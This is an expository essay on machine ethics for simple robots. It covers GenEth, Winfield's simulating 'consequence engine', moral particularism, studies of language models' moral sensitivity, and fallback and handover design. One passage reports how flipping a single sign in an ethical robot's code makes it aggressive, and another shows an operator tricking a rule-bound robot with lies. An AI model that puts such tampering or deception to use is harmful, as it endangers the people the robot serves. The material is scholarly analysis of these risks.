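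The program is better at catching inconsistency. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, it reports a contradiction, and the ethicist has to name a missing duty or use a finer scale. It can also trace each clause back to the cases that produced it, so a critic of the clause can see which judgement to dispute. Anderson and Anderson chose the technique partly for this reason and partly because it works with few examples. They had also proved earlier that adding up duties with fixed weights can't capture how the duties interact.

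### How far other ethicists agreed

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth to find principles for four subjects: reminding patients about medication, deciding whether to ask a patient to reconsider a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They then put 28 questions to five ethicists, whose answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%.

That figure overstates how well the program did. About 60% of the questions were cases it had learned from, which its principles fit by design. One of the five ethicists had worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%.

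Anderson and Anderson stress that a majority of the five ethicists agreed with the program on every question. The 17 disagreements were spread over 11 questions, with at most two on any question, so six questions must have had two disagreements each. The project's own ethicist, who helped build the program, never disagreed with it. The four outside ethicists were therefore evenly split on those six questions, and the program had a majority only because the project's ethicist was counted.

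The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind, a problem much like that of Mrs Novak and her tablet. Anderson and Anderson think people are less likely to use machines for such sensitive decisions, and they say machines shouldn't decide anything on which ethicists genuinely disagree. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of 48 ethical machines, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) object that a decision not to act also has a moral dimension. They seem right about the reminder robot, because doing nothing after a refusal in effect accepts it.

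The test also left out what would be hardest for a simple machine, recognizing what matters morally in a situation. The principle compares scores, and in the test people had already described each situation in moral terms. A robot would have to work out for itself whether someone is in danger and how serious the danger is. Anderson and Anderson leave this to other parts of the machine.

### A robot that simulates its next move

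Alan Winfield's harm-minimising robot predicts danger by simulating its possible actions. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes the robot's "consequence engine", a simulator containing models of the robot, anyone nearby and their surroundings. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next and scores the danger to the robot and to the human from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

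They explain the scoring with a person who is walking towards a hole in the ground. The robot has four possible actions:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

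If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it considers only the least dangerous action for the human. In this case it moves ahead and to the right, and bumps into her before she reaches the hole.

The rule gives the human's safety absolute priority. Suppose one action scored 3 for the human and 10 for the robot, and another scored 4 for the human and 0 for the robot. The robot would choose the first and destroy itself to lower the human's danger score by one point. In a talk on this work, *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, Winfield (2025) also describes the chosen action as the one with the lowest combined score. Ahead right wins by that method too, with a total of 8. But in the invented example, the combined score favours the second action, by 4 to 13. Simulation can't show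 which method is right, because both use the same predictions.

In the experiments, small wheeled robots called e-pucks filled all the roles, including the "human". The "human" could avoid obstacles but couldn't detect the hole, which was a marked area 60 cm square. The ethical robot got the position of everything from tracking cameras, and its simulator ran on a laptop because the robot's own computer was too weak. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in half a second it could simulate 10 seconds of each of 30 possible actions. It then started again with updated positions.

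With one endangered "human", the ethical robot succeeded in every run. It left its route, blocked the other robot's path so that it turned aside, then continued to its destination. The simulator assumed, not quite correctly, that the other robot would travel in a straight line, but restarting the simulation every half second corrected the errors as the two robots came closer.

Winfield and colleagues then added a second "human", heading for the hole from the same distance. The ethical robot rescued at least one of them in 19 of 33 runs (about 58%) and both in 3 (9%). In some of the other 14 runs, it turned towards one, then towards the other, and reached neither in time.

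The robot hesitated because it reassessed the situation every half second and kept no record of its earlier choice. With the two "humans" in equal danger, a slight change in position could reverse its decision. This constant reassessment had made the first rescue reliable but made the second unreliable. Most of the successes were luck, because the robots never started in exactly the same places or at exactly the same moment. Sometimes the simulator detected danger to one "human" first, and the ethical robot was already on its way before the simulator detected danger to the other.

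Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a rule for choosing between the two because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering considerations. That is a good reason not to program a preference between, say, a child and an adult, but a weaker one for letting the robot switch back and forth between two identical victims. A rule to finish the rescue it had started would have favoured neither. Even that rule has a moral drawback if the second person turns out to be in more danger, but it would surely have been better than rescuing nobody in 14 runs.

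### One changed line

*An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) reports four experiments that transferred the idea to humanoid robots, with a separate "ethical layer" that checked the robot's actions against Asimov's laws. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) used a version of this layer to test how easily someone could corrupt it.

The guessing game had two buttons on the floor, one of which earned a reward and the other a penalty. A robot standing in for a human walked towards one of them without knowing which was which. Its robot assistant knew which button earned the reward. About once a second, the assistant predicted the result of five actions it could take: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button. It assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed.

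The assistant scored each result for the human with the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is her final distance, in metres, from the wrong button. If she ended up on the wrong button, q was about 0.08. Half a metre away it was about 0.92, and further off it was nearly 1. The assistant calculated the same score for itself from its own final position. It stepped in only if the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

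Changing one line of code, the line that says which score the assistant should maximise, gave it three different characters:

| Assistant | Score it maximises | If the human heads for the right button | If she heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Hers | Does nothing | Points to the right one |
| Competitive | Its own | Goes there itself and blocks her | Goes to the right one itself |
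| Aggressive | Minus hers | Points to the wrong one | Does nothing |

Adding a minus sign was enough to make the assistant aggressive. Vanderelst and Winfield say this is hardly surprising, because a robot needs the same abilities to help people as to harm them. They worry about dishonest manufacturers, about owners or technicians who choose bad settings, and most of all about hackers. Encryption could make tampering harder, but they doubt it would stop a determined attacker. They conclude that there are serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into robots such as driverless cars. Winfield has written that two years earlier he thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks.

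Leaving out the ethics might not help much. The assistant is dangerous because it can predict what a person will do, and a driverless car needs that ability anyway to avoid pedestrians. Vanderelst and Winfield reply that a car without explicit ethics is much harder to turn into a weapon, because a few rules control an explicitly ethical robot's behaviour. That may be true, but an experiment in which the programmers corrupted their own robot doesn't show how much harder it is.

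The risk is also much smaller for a machine that predicts very little. If somebody reversed the rule in Bendel's insect-sparing vacuum cleaner, it would suck up ladybirds and stop for crumbs, but it would be of little use as a weapon. The menu of animal settings that Bendel suggests is the kind of feature Vanderelst and Winfield advise against, but it seems harmless in a vacuum cleaner. A menu that let anyone change how much a patient's refusal counts would be more worrying.

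### What followed

Neither demonstration led to ethical robots in ordinary use. Winfield said in 2025 that there were no real-world ethical robots and that there probably wouldn't be any for some years. He described machine ethics as basic research by a very small community.

*Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that reason with logic, systems that assign numbers to outcomes and systems that learn from examples. The learning systems now often use far larger collections of judgements than GenEth's six driving cases. The Moral Machine website gathered over 40 million answers from the public about unavoidable car accidents, and the Andersons took part in a project that used this data. Large collections cover more situations, but they record what people happen to think. Zhong and colleagues also warn that systems that learn only from examples are hard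 to explain or justify.

Systems that score outcomes have remained easier to build than those based on logic. Zhong and colleagues describe a home robot from 2017 that decides whether to carry out an order for food. It gives each action between −5 and 5 points under each of Asimov's three laws, adds up the points and picks the action with the highest total. Adding the points can override Asimov's ranking of the laws, which puts preventing harm first. If the food scored −4 for harm and 5 for obedience, the total of 1 would count in favour of serving it.

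In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) criticise most earlier systems for choosing whichever action looks best in the short term, and for either ignoring uncertainty or averaging over it. Their method plans a sequence of actions under several moral theories at once. The people responsible for the machine choose the theories and may rank them.

Their test case concerns Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could take some from his neighbour Carla without permission. His next delivery is two hours away. He has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving both hours is 16% (0.4 × 0.4). If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, taking the insulin has an expected value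 of −5 and waiting has one of −8.4. A utilitarian would tell Hal to take the insulin, but someone who believes in a strict duty not to steal would tell him to wait.

Kolker and colleagues compare plans by a method called hypothetical retrospection, which they take from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome, the planner checks whether somebody looking back from it could fairly criticise the decision, given what was foreseeable at the time. It then chooses the plan with the lowest probability of such criticism. For example, a company might choose between selling a beauty product and researching a drug that has a 50% chance of saving lives. People could fairly criticise the company for selling the beauty product, because it passed up the chance to save lives, but not for research that failed, because the risk was worth taking.

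This handles luck better than the consequence engine's danger scores do. It may also suit simple machines in one respect, because the planning happens in advance and the machine could store the finished plan. But Hal's problem has only six possible situations and two hours of decisions. In a nursing home, somebody would have to supply probabilities for everything that might happen after a resident refuses a tablet, and if those probabilities were made up, the plan would be just as unreliable.

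### Choosing between the methods

Designers can compare GenEth and the consequence engine with written rules, such as those for the care robot ALMI:

| | Written rules | Learned principle (GenEth) | Simulation (consequence engine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed | No judged cases, but people must foresee situations and exceptions | A few judged cases and a score for every duty | No judged cases, but accurate models of the robot, people and surroundings |
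| Computing needed | Very little | Little once the program has found the principle, apart from scoring the options | A lot: 30 simulations every half second, or 900 to try every pair of actions in a row |
| Ease of checking | Good; software can search for conflicts | Fairly good; each clause traces back to cases, but the scores are open to dispute | Poor; behaviour depends on the models and on chance |
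| New cases | The machine may apply the wrong rule or none | Always compares the options, but may stretch a verdict too far | Copes with new positions, but not with anything missing from its models |

The consequence engine's main weakness is that it is hard to check, even though its ethical rule is only a few lines long. An inspector who had read the rule and knew that the robot always rescued one "human" would probably not have predicted that it would often rescue neither of two. She would have had to run it many times to find out. With GenEth, she could find the fault about the swerving driver by working through the rule on paper, provided she thought to test that case.

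The main reason to consider simulation is that it can handle new cases. If a mower can predict where a running child will be in two seconds, it can stop before she arrives, without needing a separate rule for each part of the garden. But the prediction is only as reliable as its assumptions. The e-puck simulator assumed straight-line movement and used a preprogrammed map. It would fail with a toddler who keeps changing direction in a garden full of toys that aren't on the map. A mower that stops its blades whenever anything child-sized comes near needs no prediction and is probably safer.

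The methods also depend on one another more than the table suggests. The consequence engine contains a written rule for what the robot should do with the danger scores, and GenEth's principle needs scores that a robot might have to get by simulation. A machine also doesn't have to carry the program that learned its principle. A designer could use GenEth to find out what a group of nurses agrees on, test the resulting clauses on awkward cases, and give the reminder robot only the finished rules. This is probably the best use of the program for a simple autonomous agent, since it keeps the learning where people can still correct it.

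## Whether the morally relevant features can be listed in advance

The ethicists who tested GenEth read cases in which somebody had already identified the morally relevant features, but a robot has to work without that help. Suppose a girl's hamster has died, and she has laid a ring of dry leaves around its shoebox on her bedroom carpet for a funeral. The robot vacuum comes in at its usual time. A visitor who had never met the family would stop at the door, though she might not be able to name a rule against vacuuming up leaves.

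Some philosophers think the most important moral skill is the ability to see which features of a situation matter morally, and that nobody can write this skill down. If they are right, any restricted sub-theory leaves out what the machine needs most, however carefully people have justified and checked its rules.

### Moral sensitivity

Joris Graff makes this objection in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024). He follows philosophers inspired by Aristotle, such as John McDowell and Martha Nussbaum, who hold that a good person needs moral sensitivity, the practical skill of recognising which features of a situation matter morally and how they matter. In outline, the argument goes like this:

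1. An agent can act well in a wide range of situations only if it has moral sensitivity.
2. Nobody can fully codify moral sensitivity, because new situations keep presenting relevant features that no set of rules mentions.
3. A machine with fixed rules can't respond to features its rules don't mention, so it lacks full moral sensitivity.
4. A machine that learns from examples may extend them in ways that people would find absurd. People extend them sensibly because they share what Wittgenstein called a form of life (roughly, their common activities and reactions), and machines don't take part in it.
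5. So neither kind of machine is likely to be fully competent morally.

Groff and Symons (2023) similarly hold that full moral virtue, as Aristotle understood it, resists a straightforwardly algorithmic treatment.

The fourth step is the weakest because it identifies a risk, not an impossibility. GenEth extended a verdict about dangerous speeding to mild speeding, but one more case would probably have corrected the error. *Embodied AI and Artificial Moral Agency* considers the deeper obstacle that moral sensitivity may depend on having a body with hormones and feelings. But simple autonomous agents usually have fixed rules, so for them the objection needs only the first three steps. Most of the dispute is about the second step.

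### Reasons that change sides

Jonathan Dancy, who doubted that any rules determine how a small difference between two situations changes what is appropriate, defends the second step. He is a particularist, meaning he thinks moral judgement doesn't depend on a supply of principles. His main reason is that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives the example of breaking the law. The fact that an act is illegal is often a reason not to do it. But if the law interferes in people's private lives, the same fact may be a reason to do it, as a protest. The illegality then counts in favour of the act, rather than counting against it and being outweighed by other reasons. Reasons for belief work the same way. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone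 who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think it is blue.

Leaves on the carpet can also count either for or against vacuuming. On most days they are a reason to vacuum there, but during the funeral they are a reason to keep out.

A designer could try to write exceptions into the machine's rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes opponents of particularism who do this when they replace "killing is wrong" with "killing is wrong except in self-defence". A designer who told the vacuum cleaner not to pick up leaves at funerals would also need exceptions for leaves a child has collected for school or used to mark a trail in a game, and then an exception to those for leaves the child has finished with. *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007) describes particularists as claiming that nobody can state in finite terms when a feature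 gives a reason for or against an act, which would mean the designer could never complete the list of exceptions.

Hooker questions whether variable reasons support particularism at all. This doubt is understandable, since a single rule might govern the variation. For example, "Vacuum up leaves unless somebody put them there on purpose" covers the funeral, the school project and the game. This is a good rule for a person, but a vacuum cleaner can't apply it because its camera can't detect people's purposes.

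### One rule and some soda cans

Engineers call a related difficulty the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* reports that Jerry Fodor asked how a program determines which beliefs a robot should re-evaluate when it acts. Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The first model pulls out the wagon carrying the battery without inferring that the bomb on the same wagon will come too. The second is still working out irrelevant consequences when the bomb goes off, and the third is still listing consequences it should ignore.

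*What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) connects this problem with particularism. It argues that the frame problem supports the view that exceptionless principles can't capture all of morality, and that people can master morality without them.

Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, shows that even a single moral rule can be hard to implement. He imagines a robot that is forbidden to knock down any tower of soda cans that doesn't belong to its operator. When the operator orders it to knock down a red tower whose owner is away, the robot refuses. The operator then steers it in front of the tower and tells it to go straight. It drives through the cans because nobody programmed it to infer that going straight would destroy them. The programmers can add that inference, but they will then need others for a red tower hidden behind another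 one and for a tower that topples into its neighbour.

Next the operator lies. He says the robot's sensor is faulty and the tower is green. After the programmers teach the robot to trust its sensors, he says the absent owner has given him the tower. A robot that stops believing anyone who gives a forbidden order can resist these tricks, but it also ignores a user who has forgotten which tower is whose. Briggs concludes that the robot must work out whether the operator knows the rule, knows that his order would break it, and still wants the order carried out.

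The moral rule is perfect, and every failure comes from the facts the robot feeds into it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that a short list of rules will make a machine simple. However, a designer can avoid much of it by giving the robot fewer abilities. A robot that ignores spoken claims about ownership can't be misled by false ones. If it also keeps half a metre away from every tower, it doesn't have to predict which towers will knock over others. This robot would be less useful, since it couldn't knock down the operator's own towers, but makers of vacuum cleaners can often accept such a loss.

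### Detecting, noticing and weighing

The vacuum cleaner could ruin the funeral in three ways. Its camera might not detect brown leaves on a brown carpet. It might detect the leaves but have nothing in its program to distinguish them from any others. Or it might identify them as a child's arrangement and still give more weight to a clean floor.

Graff's argument is about the failure that occurs when nothing in the program reflects that leaves can matter to somebody. A better camera would solve the detection problem, and the manufacturer could change the weights, but neither would fix this failure. It is easy to confuse with failing to detect an object because the machine does the same thing in both cases.

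Scheutz, in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, holds that a machine must first recognise that a situation is morally charged. He imagines a cat that jumps onto a stationary robot vacuum cleaner. The machine starts moving, and the frightened cat sprains its ankle jumping off. The machine failed to detect the cat because it had no sensor for a weight on its lid, and a designer would fit one only if she had thought of cats. People know without being told that cats sit on things and startle easily. Charisi and colleagues said that somebody must install this sort of common-sense judgement in a machine.

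In another of Scheutz's examples, the only difficulty is weighing the relevant features against each other. A patient in severe pain asks a care robot for a painkiller that the robot knows to be harmless in her case. The robot must consult a supervisor before giving any medicine, but the connection is down. It has detected the pain, and under its instructions both the pain and the duty to consult are important, but it still needs a way to choose between them. GenEth and written priorities can help with that choice, but they don't help in the cat example.

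### What a narrow task leaves out

Defenders of restricted theories can reply that a vacuum cleaner needs to recognise only those morally relevant features of a home that it could affect. A couple's divorce may matter a great deal, but the vacuum cleaner can hardly make it better or worse. It can suck things up, push them, trip people, make a noise and perhaps film the room, and for each of these a designer can ask who or what it might harm.

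The list gets much longer when a machine can perform more actions and combine objects. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) argues that hand-written safety rules become impractical in cluttered rooms because objects and actions can be combined in too many ways. Microwaving food, for instance, is safe in a ceramic bowl but dangerous in a metal one. Suppose a home contains 50 kinds of object. If a machine can do only one thing, to one object at a time, there are 50 cases to check, which a designer could do in an afternoon. If a kitchen robot has ten actions, each involving two kinds of object, there are 12,250 cases (ten for each of 1,225 pairs).

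Particularists can accept much of this. The Stanford entry on particularism allows that some reasons may never vary, as long as morality doesn't depend on them. Cullity and Holton (2002), in *Particularism and Moral Theory*, discuss a weak particularism on which some features always count the same way while others vary. And for a feature to count for an act in one case and against it in another, something else in the situation has to change, which a narrow task mostly prevents. Illegality can favour an act of protest, for example, but a mower never has to decide whether to protest. A live hedgehog in front of the blade is a reason to stop in practically every garden where the mower will work.

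The Stanford entry also calls moral principles "at best crutches" that a morally sensitive person wouldn't need. That may be a good reason for such a person to stop using them, but the mower has no moral sensitivity to rely on instead.

The weakness of this reply is that a narrow task doesn't guarantee narrow surroundings. The vacuum cleaner was doing its usual job when it reached the funeral. A list of kinds of object couldn't have saved the leaves, since they were the same kind as on any other day. Scheutz similarly distinguishes limited domains, where designers might work out decisions beforehand, from open worlds, where they can't because new situations are likely, but a bedroom falls somewhere in between.

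An incomplete list can still be good enough if the omissions lead only to minor harm that can be repaired. The girl who loses her leaves may cry, but she can collect more, and the manufacturer can add a setting that keeps the machine out of her room. An omission that lets a machine push a toddler downstairs should be found before anyone is hurt. So the designer needs to know the worst thing the machine could do to something missing from the list more than she needs to know everything that could matter.

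### A quiet home and a busy pavement

Graff himself suggests that artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted domains of public morality, where moral sensitivity plays a smaller role. He presumably means areas where people expect decisions to follow explicit rules that apply to everyone alike. This concession helps the case for simple machines, but it is less clear which of them it covers.

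A quiet home is a restricted environment. An old woman who lives alone has the same furniture every day and few visitors, so her robot vacuum cleaner rarely encounters anything new, and she can tell it where not to go. But the things that matter in her home may matter only to her. A robot that could also tidy might throw away the newspaper her husband was reading on the day he died, because no public rule protects old newspapers. Her vacuum cleaner is safe mainly because it can't reach the newspaper on the table.

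A delivery robot on a busy pavement works in a public setting that isn't very restricted. Nobody expects it to know a stranger's history, and designers can give it explicit rules, such as to give way to pedestrians and not to block entrances. But it passes blind people with canes, toddlers, queues, dogs and sometimes drunk people, and even stopping, which is usually the safest action, can be wrong. In one of Scheutz's examples, a warehouse robot detects a worker nearby and stops so suddenly that he runs into it. In 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student in Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, wrote that a delivery robot had stopped on the ramp up to the pavement while she was crossing the road, leaving her in the street as the traffic lights changed.

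A rule against waiting on ramps is easy to write and would have prevented this, but a design team could easily forget it if none of its members uses a wheelchair. The explicit rules of public life do make a robot's task simpler, but a robot that lacks a rule it needs can do more harm on the pavement than in a bedroom. The concession therefore seems sound for a vacuum cleaner in a home, but because the machine can't do much harm there, which has little to do with public morality.

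### Do language models notice what matters?

A robot might get its moral sensitivity from a large language model, if such models have any. Researchers have tested this several times since 2025, with mixed results.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared six models with members of the public. In the first experiment, both groups answered questions about 12 published moral stories, and 590 assessors compared pairs of answers. Four of the models did better than the humans at identifying the morally relevant features. The second experiment used 12 new stories with the important facts buried in irrelevant detail. There, three models did worse than the humans, and none did significantly better. The estimated chance that an assessor would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to a human's was about 53% in the first experiment and 41% in the second.

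The irrelevant detail may not explain all of that drop. The published stories could have been in the models' training data, and the second experiment also had different assessors. In both experiments, the models' answers were compared with the best of several human answers for each story, which made the comparison fairly demanding.

A year later, much the same group reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026). They gave eight newer models 1,000 short cases, with and without distractions such as irrelevant details, emotional anecdotes or an unrelated chat, and measured how similar the listed features were in meaning. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed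 but had little effect on the content of the lists. In several conditions, a much smaller model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored no better than if the cases had been unrelated.

Stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that overlooked the same thing in both versions would still score well. The cases, which another model wrote, were also easy in one respect, because software rejected those with too few morally charged words. Models may rely heavily on such words. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) examined patterns of internal activity that appear to represent morality in 14 models. The patterns depended heavily on the last words of the prompt. When "ethically" replaced "morally" at the end of the prompt, about four fifths of the activity remained, and when "logically" replaced it, about a third did. Putting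 "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence produced hardly more activity than giving no cue.

Other results suggest the same. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models missed moral content unless their instructions encouraged them to find more of it. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that large models often overreact to particular wordings but barely change their answers in cases where people's judgements change a lot.

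Small models matter most here because a cheap robot couldn't run a large one itself. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, morally irrelevant stories, such as one about a foul smell, before moral choices. In cases with a clearly right answer, an unpleasant story lowered one 3-billion-parameter model's probability of choosing the moral action by over 30% on average. Pleasant stories lowered it too, so much of the effect probably came from adding any story. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help. Unpleasant pictures had an effect of less than 2%.

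None of these experiments quite tests whether a model identifies a moral feature unprompted. Kilov and colleagues asked for a list of morally relevant features, and Shaw and colleagues offered a choice between two actions, which already indicates what is at issue. Tests with household tasks come closer. *IS-Bench* (2025) put agents controlled by vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text, into simulated homes where their actions could create new hazards. The agents completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely.

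Lu and colleagues think that such models fail because they look at the wrong things, not because they reason badly. The models did better when the researchers drew boxes around the relevant objects in a picture. But a box around a metal bowl also marks the bowl as important, so the result doesn't show whether the models had failed to see the metal or failed to see that it mattered. The researchers then trained models to draw the boxes themselves, using about 16,000 pictures of safe and unsafe scenes. This improved risk identification by about 31% for a model with 4 billion parameters and 42% for one with 8 billion. The pictures covered 33 safety principles that people had compiled beforehand. In this case, a short list of what matters was available, and the models needed thousands of examples to recognise when it applied.

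Little of this applies to a small robot. The text experiments start from a written description, in which somebody has already decided that the leaves are worth mentioning, while a robot vacuum has to start from a camera image, if it has a camera. Even the small models that Shaw and colleagues tested ran on two desktop graphics cards, which are too big to fit in a robot vacuum. A robot could send its pictures to a larger model elsewhere, but it would need an answer before it reached the leaves. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) treats the balance between speed and accurate detection as a central problem for household robots.

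The results may be more useful to the designer than to the machine. She can describe a bedroom, ask a large model what a vacuum cleaner might harm there, and take as long as she likes to consider the answer. The answer might well include cats. She would still have to throw out the silly suggestions and decide which of the others the machine could detect.

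## Setting limits: scope, default actions and handing over

Even a designer who asks a large model what a vacuum cleaner might harm will leave something out, so she also has to plan for situations that her rules don't cover. She can do this in four steps:

1. State the scope of the rules, meaning the situations for which she has designed and tested them.
2. Give the machine a way to detect that it has left this scope.
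3. Choose a default action for the machine to take when no rule applies or the rules conflict.
4. Arrange a handover, so that a person or a more capable system can make the decision.

Many robot vacuum cleaners already do a simple version of this. Their scope is indoor floors. A sensor underneath detects the edge of a stair and the machine backs away. If it gets stuck, it stops and sends a message to the owner's phone. These steps are much harder when the only change is in what people are doing, such as a child holding a funeral.

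### How automated cars do it

Car makers have developed these steps in the most detail. They call the scope of an automated driving system its operational design domain. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of draft UN rules, lists what a manufacturer must describe: geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, light and other traffic. A driverless taxi's domain might be the streets of one city at up to 50 km/h, by day or night, but not in snow.

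If it starts to snow or a sensor fails, the car has to reach a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe. The UN texts now use the term "mitigated risk condition" instead, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, records a proposal from May to update the last table that used the old term. The new term is more accurate because "minimal" implies that nothing else would have been safer. After reaching this condition, the car can hand over to a driver, if it has one, or to remote staff.

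A UN forum adopted global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). UN News (2026) reports that the vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human. A narrow domain presumably makes this easier, because a system that never drives in snow doesn't have to meet that standard in snow.

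A domain description is mostly physical, but deciding whom the car must watch out for is partly a moral question. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users". GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reports that some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and that the meeting postponed the question until July. Bendel's earlier decision tree exempts insects.

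### Limiting the machine instead

A designer can also limit what the machine can do, so that it needs fewer rules. Fisher and colleagues describe two traditional ways of doing this. Factory arms and automated trains work in strictly controlled environments, while robotic floor cleaners have very little power to change their surroundings. Charisi and colleagues point out that neither restriction applies to driverless vehicles.

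The energy of a moving machine gives a rough idea of how much a weak one can do:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 3 kg vacuum cleaner moving at 0.3 metres per second has 0.135 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a tennis ball dropped from 24 cm. A 30 kg delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second has 250 times as much, and a two-tonne car at 50 km/h has about 193,000 joules. The vacuum cleaner hardly needs a rule about bumping into toddlers except near stairs, where a stair gate is a better safeguard.

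Fences and weak motors have a great advantage over rules that depend on detection, such as a rule about toddlers, because they work even if the machine detects nothing.

However, some machines need their strength. A mower blade too weak to injure a hedgehog may not cut grass, and a robot strong enough to lift a patient could drop her. Limiting strength also doesn't prevent harms that require no force, such as filming someone undressed or offering a patient the same dose of medicine twice. It makes sense to limit the machine first, wherever it can still do its job, and then write rules for the dangers that remain.

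### Noticing that the rules have run out

A simple machine has a restricted theory because it can't deliberate, but its simplicity may also prevent it from detecting when deliberation is needed. This is the main difficulty with setting limits, because the default action and the handover are useless if nothing triggers them.

How bad the difficulty is depends on the kind of change:

| Machine | Physical sign of leaving scope | Moral sign of leaving scope |
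|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | A drop ahead, a blocked brush | The leaves on the carpet belong to a funeral |
| Mower | A steep tilt, a lost boundary signal | The children have buried a pet under the long grass |
| Reminder robot | An empty tray, no network | The patient takes the tablet only because the robot frightens her |
| Driverless taxi | Snow, a failed sensor | The passenger is trying to get away from someone at the destination |

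Sensors can detect everything in the middle column, but their readings may all be normal for the entries in the last column. The argument from moral sensitivity implies that no designer could complete the last column, and even the entries she thinks of are hard to express as sensor readings.

A designer could have an alarm stop the machine whenever anything looks unusual. Suppose, with invented figures, that a vacuum cleaner runs 300 times a year, and that on three of those runs something matters that its rules leave out. If the alarm goes off on two of those three runs and on 10% of the other 297, there will be about 32 alarms a year, of which about 30 are needless. Many owners would switch the alarm off.

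Letting people do the noticing is probably better. The vacuum cleaner could start only when somebody tells it that the room is free, or it could have a large stop button that a child can press. Both options make the machine less convenient and work only when somebody is at home.

### When stopping does harm

The usual default action for a simple machine is to stop. Stopping is nearly always harmless for a vacuum cleaner, but not for every machine.

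Suppose a mower has driven partly over a hedgehog when its sensors detect a problem. If it switches everything off, the blade stops but the machine's weight stays on the animal. It would do better to stop the blade and back away.

A care robot can do harm by failing to act. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that looks after diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. A patient who sleeps through a meal may develop dangerously low blood sugar, so a robot that left her alone whenever it was unsure could put her at risk. The robot's rules generally require it to wake her gently, and to alert a nurse if she isn't awake within five minutes.

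A car can stop on a level crossing or in the fast lane of a motorway. In April 2026 SAE, an engineers' association, proposed new wording for the part of the UN text on reporting cars that fail to reach a mitigated risk condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE noted in its rationale that the text doesn't require a report when a car reaches that condition in an unsafe place, and doesn't define "unsafe place".

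Moving to a better place can do more harm than stopping where the machine is. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about six metres.

A useful way to test a default action is to ask what would happen if nobody came. A vacuum cleaner could safely sit in the middle of the carpet for a week, but the diabetic patient might not be safe for even an hour, so the default in her case has to include getting help.

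### An ordering for unforeseen situations

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues gave a simulated uncrewed aircraft a more flexible fallback than a single default action. The aircraft normally follows plans prepared by its programmers, which the researchers assume are ethical. If no prepared plan fits, or one it has tried doesn't seem to be working, the aircraft requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate.

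The aircraft then applies its ethical policy, the ranking of principles that Charisi and colleagues described. It picks the plan whose worst violation is least serious. If two plans tie, it compares how many violations they have at that rank and then compares their less serious violations.

In one example, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. A higher rank means a more serious violation:

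| Route | What it might hit or damage | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Itself (1), runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Itself (1), a member of staff (3) | 3 |
| Carry straight on | An aircraft with people on board (4) | 4 |

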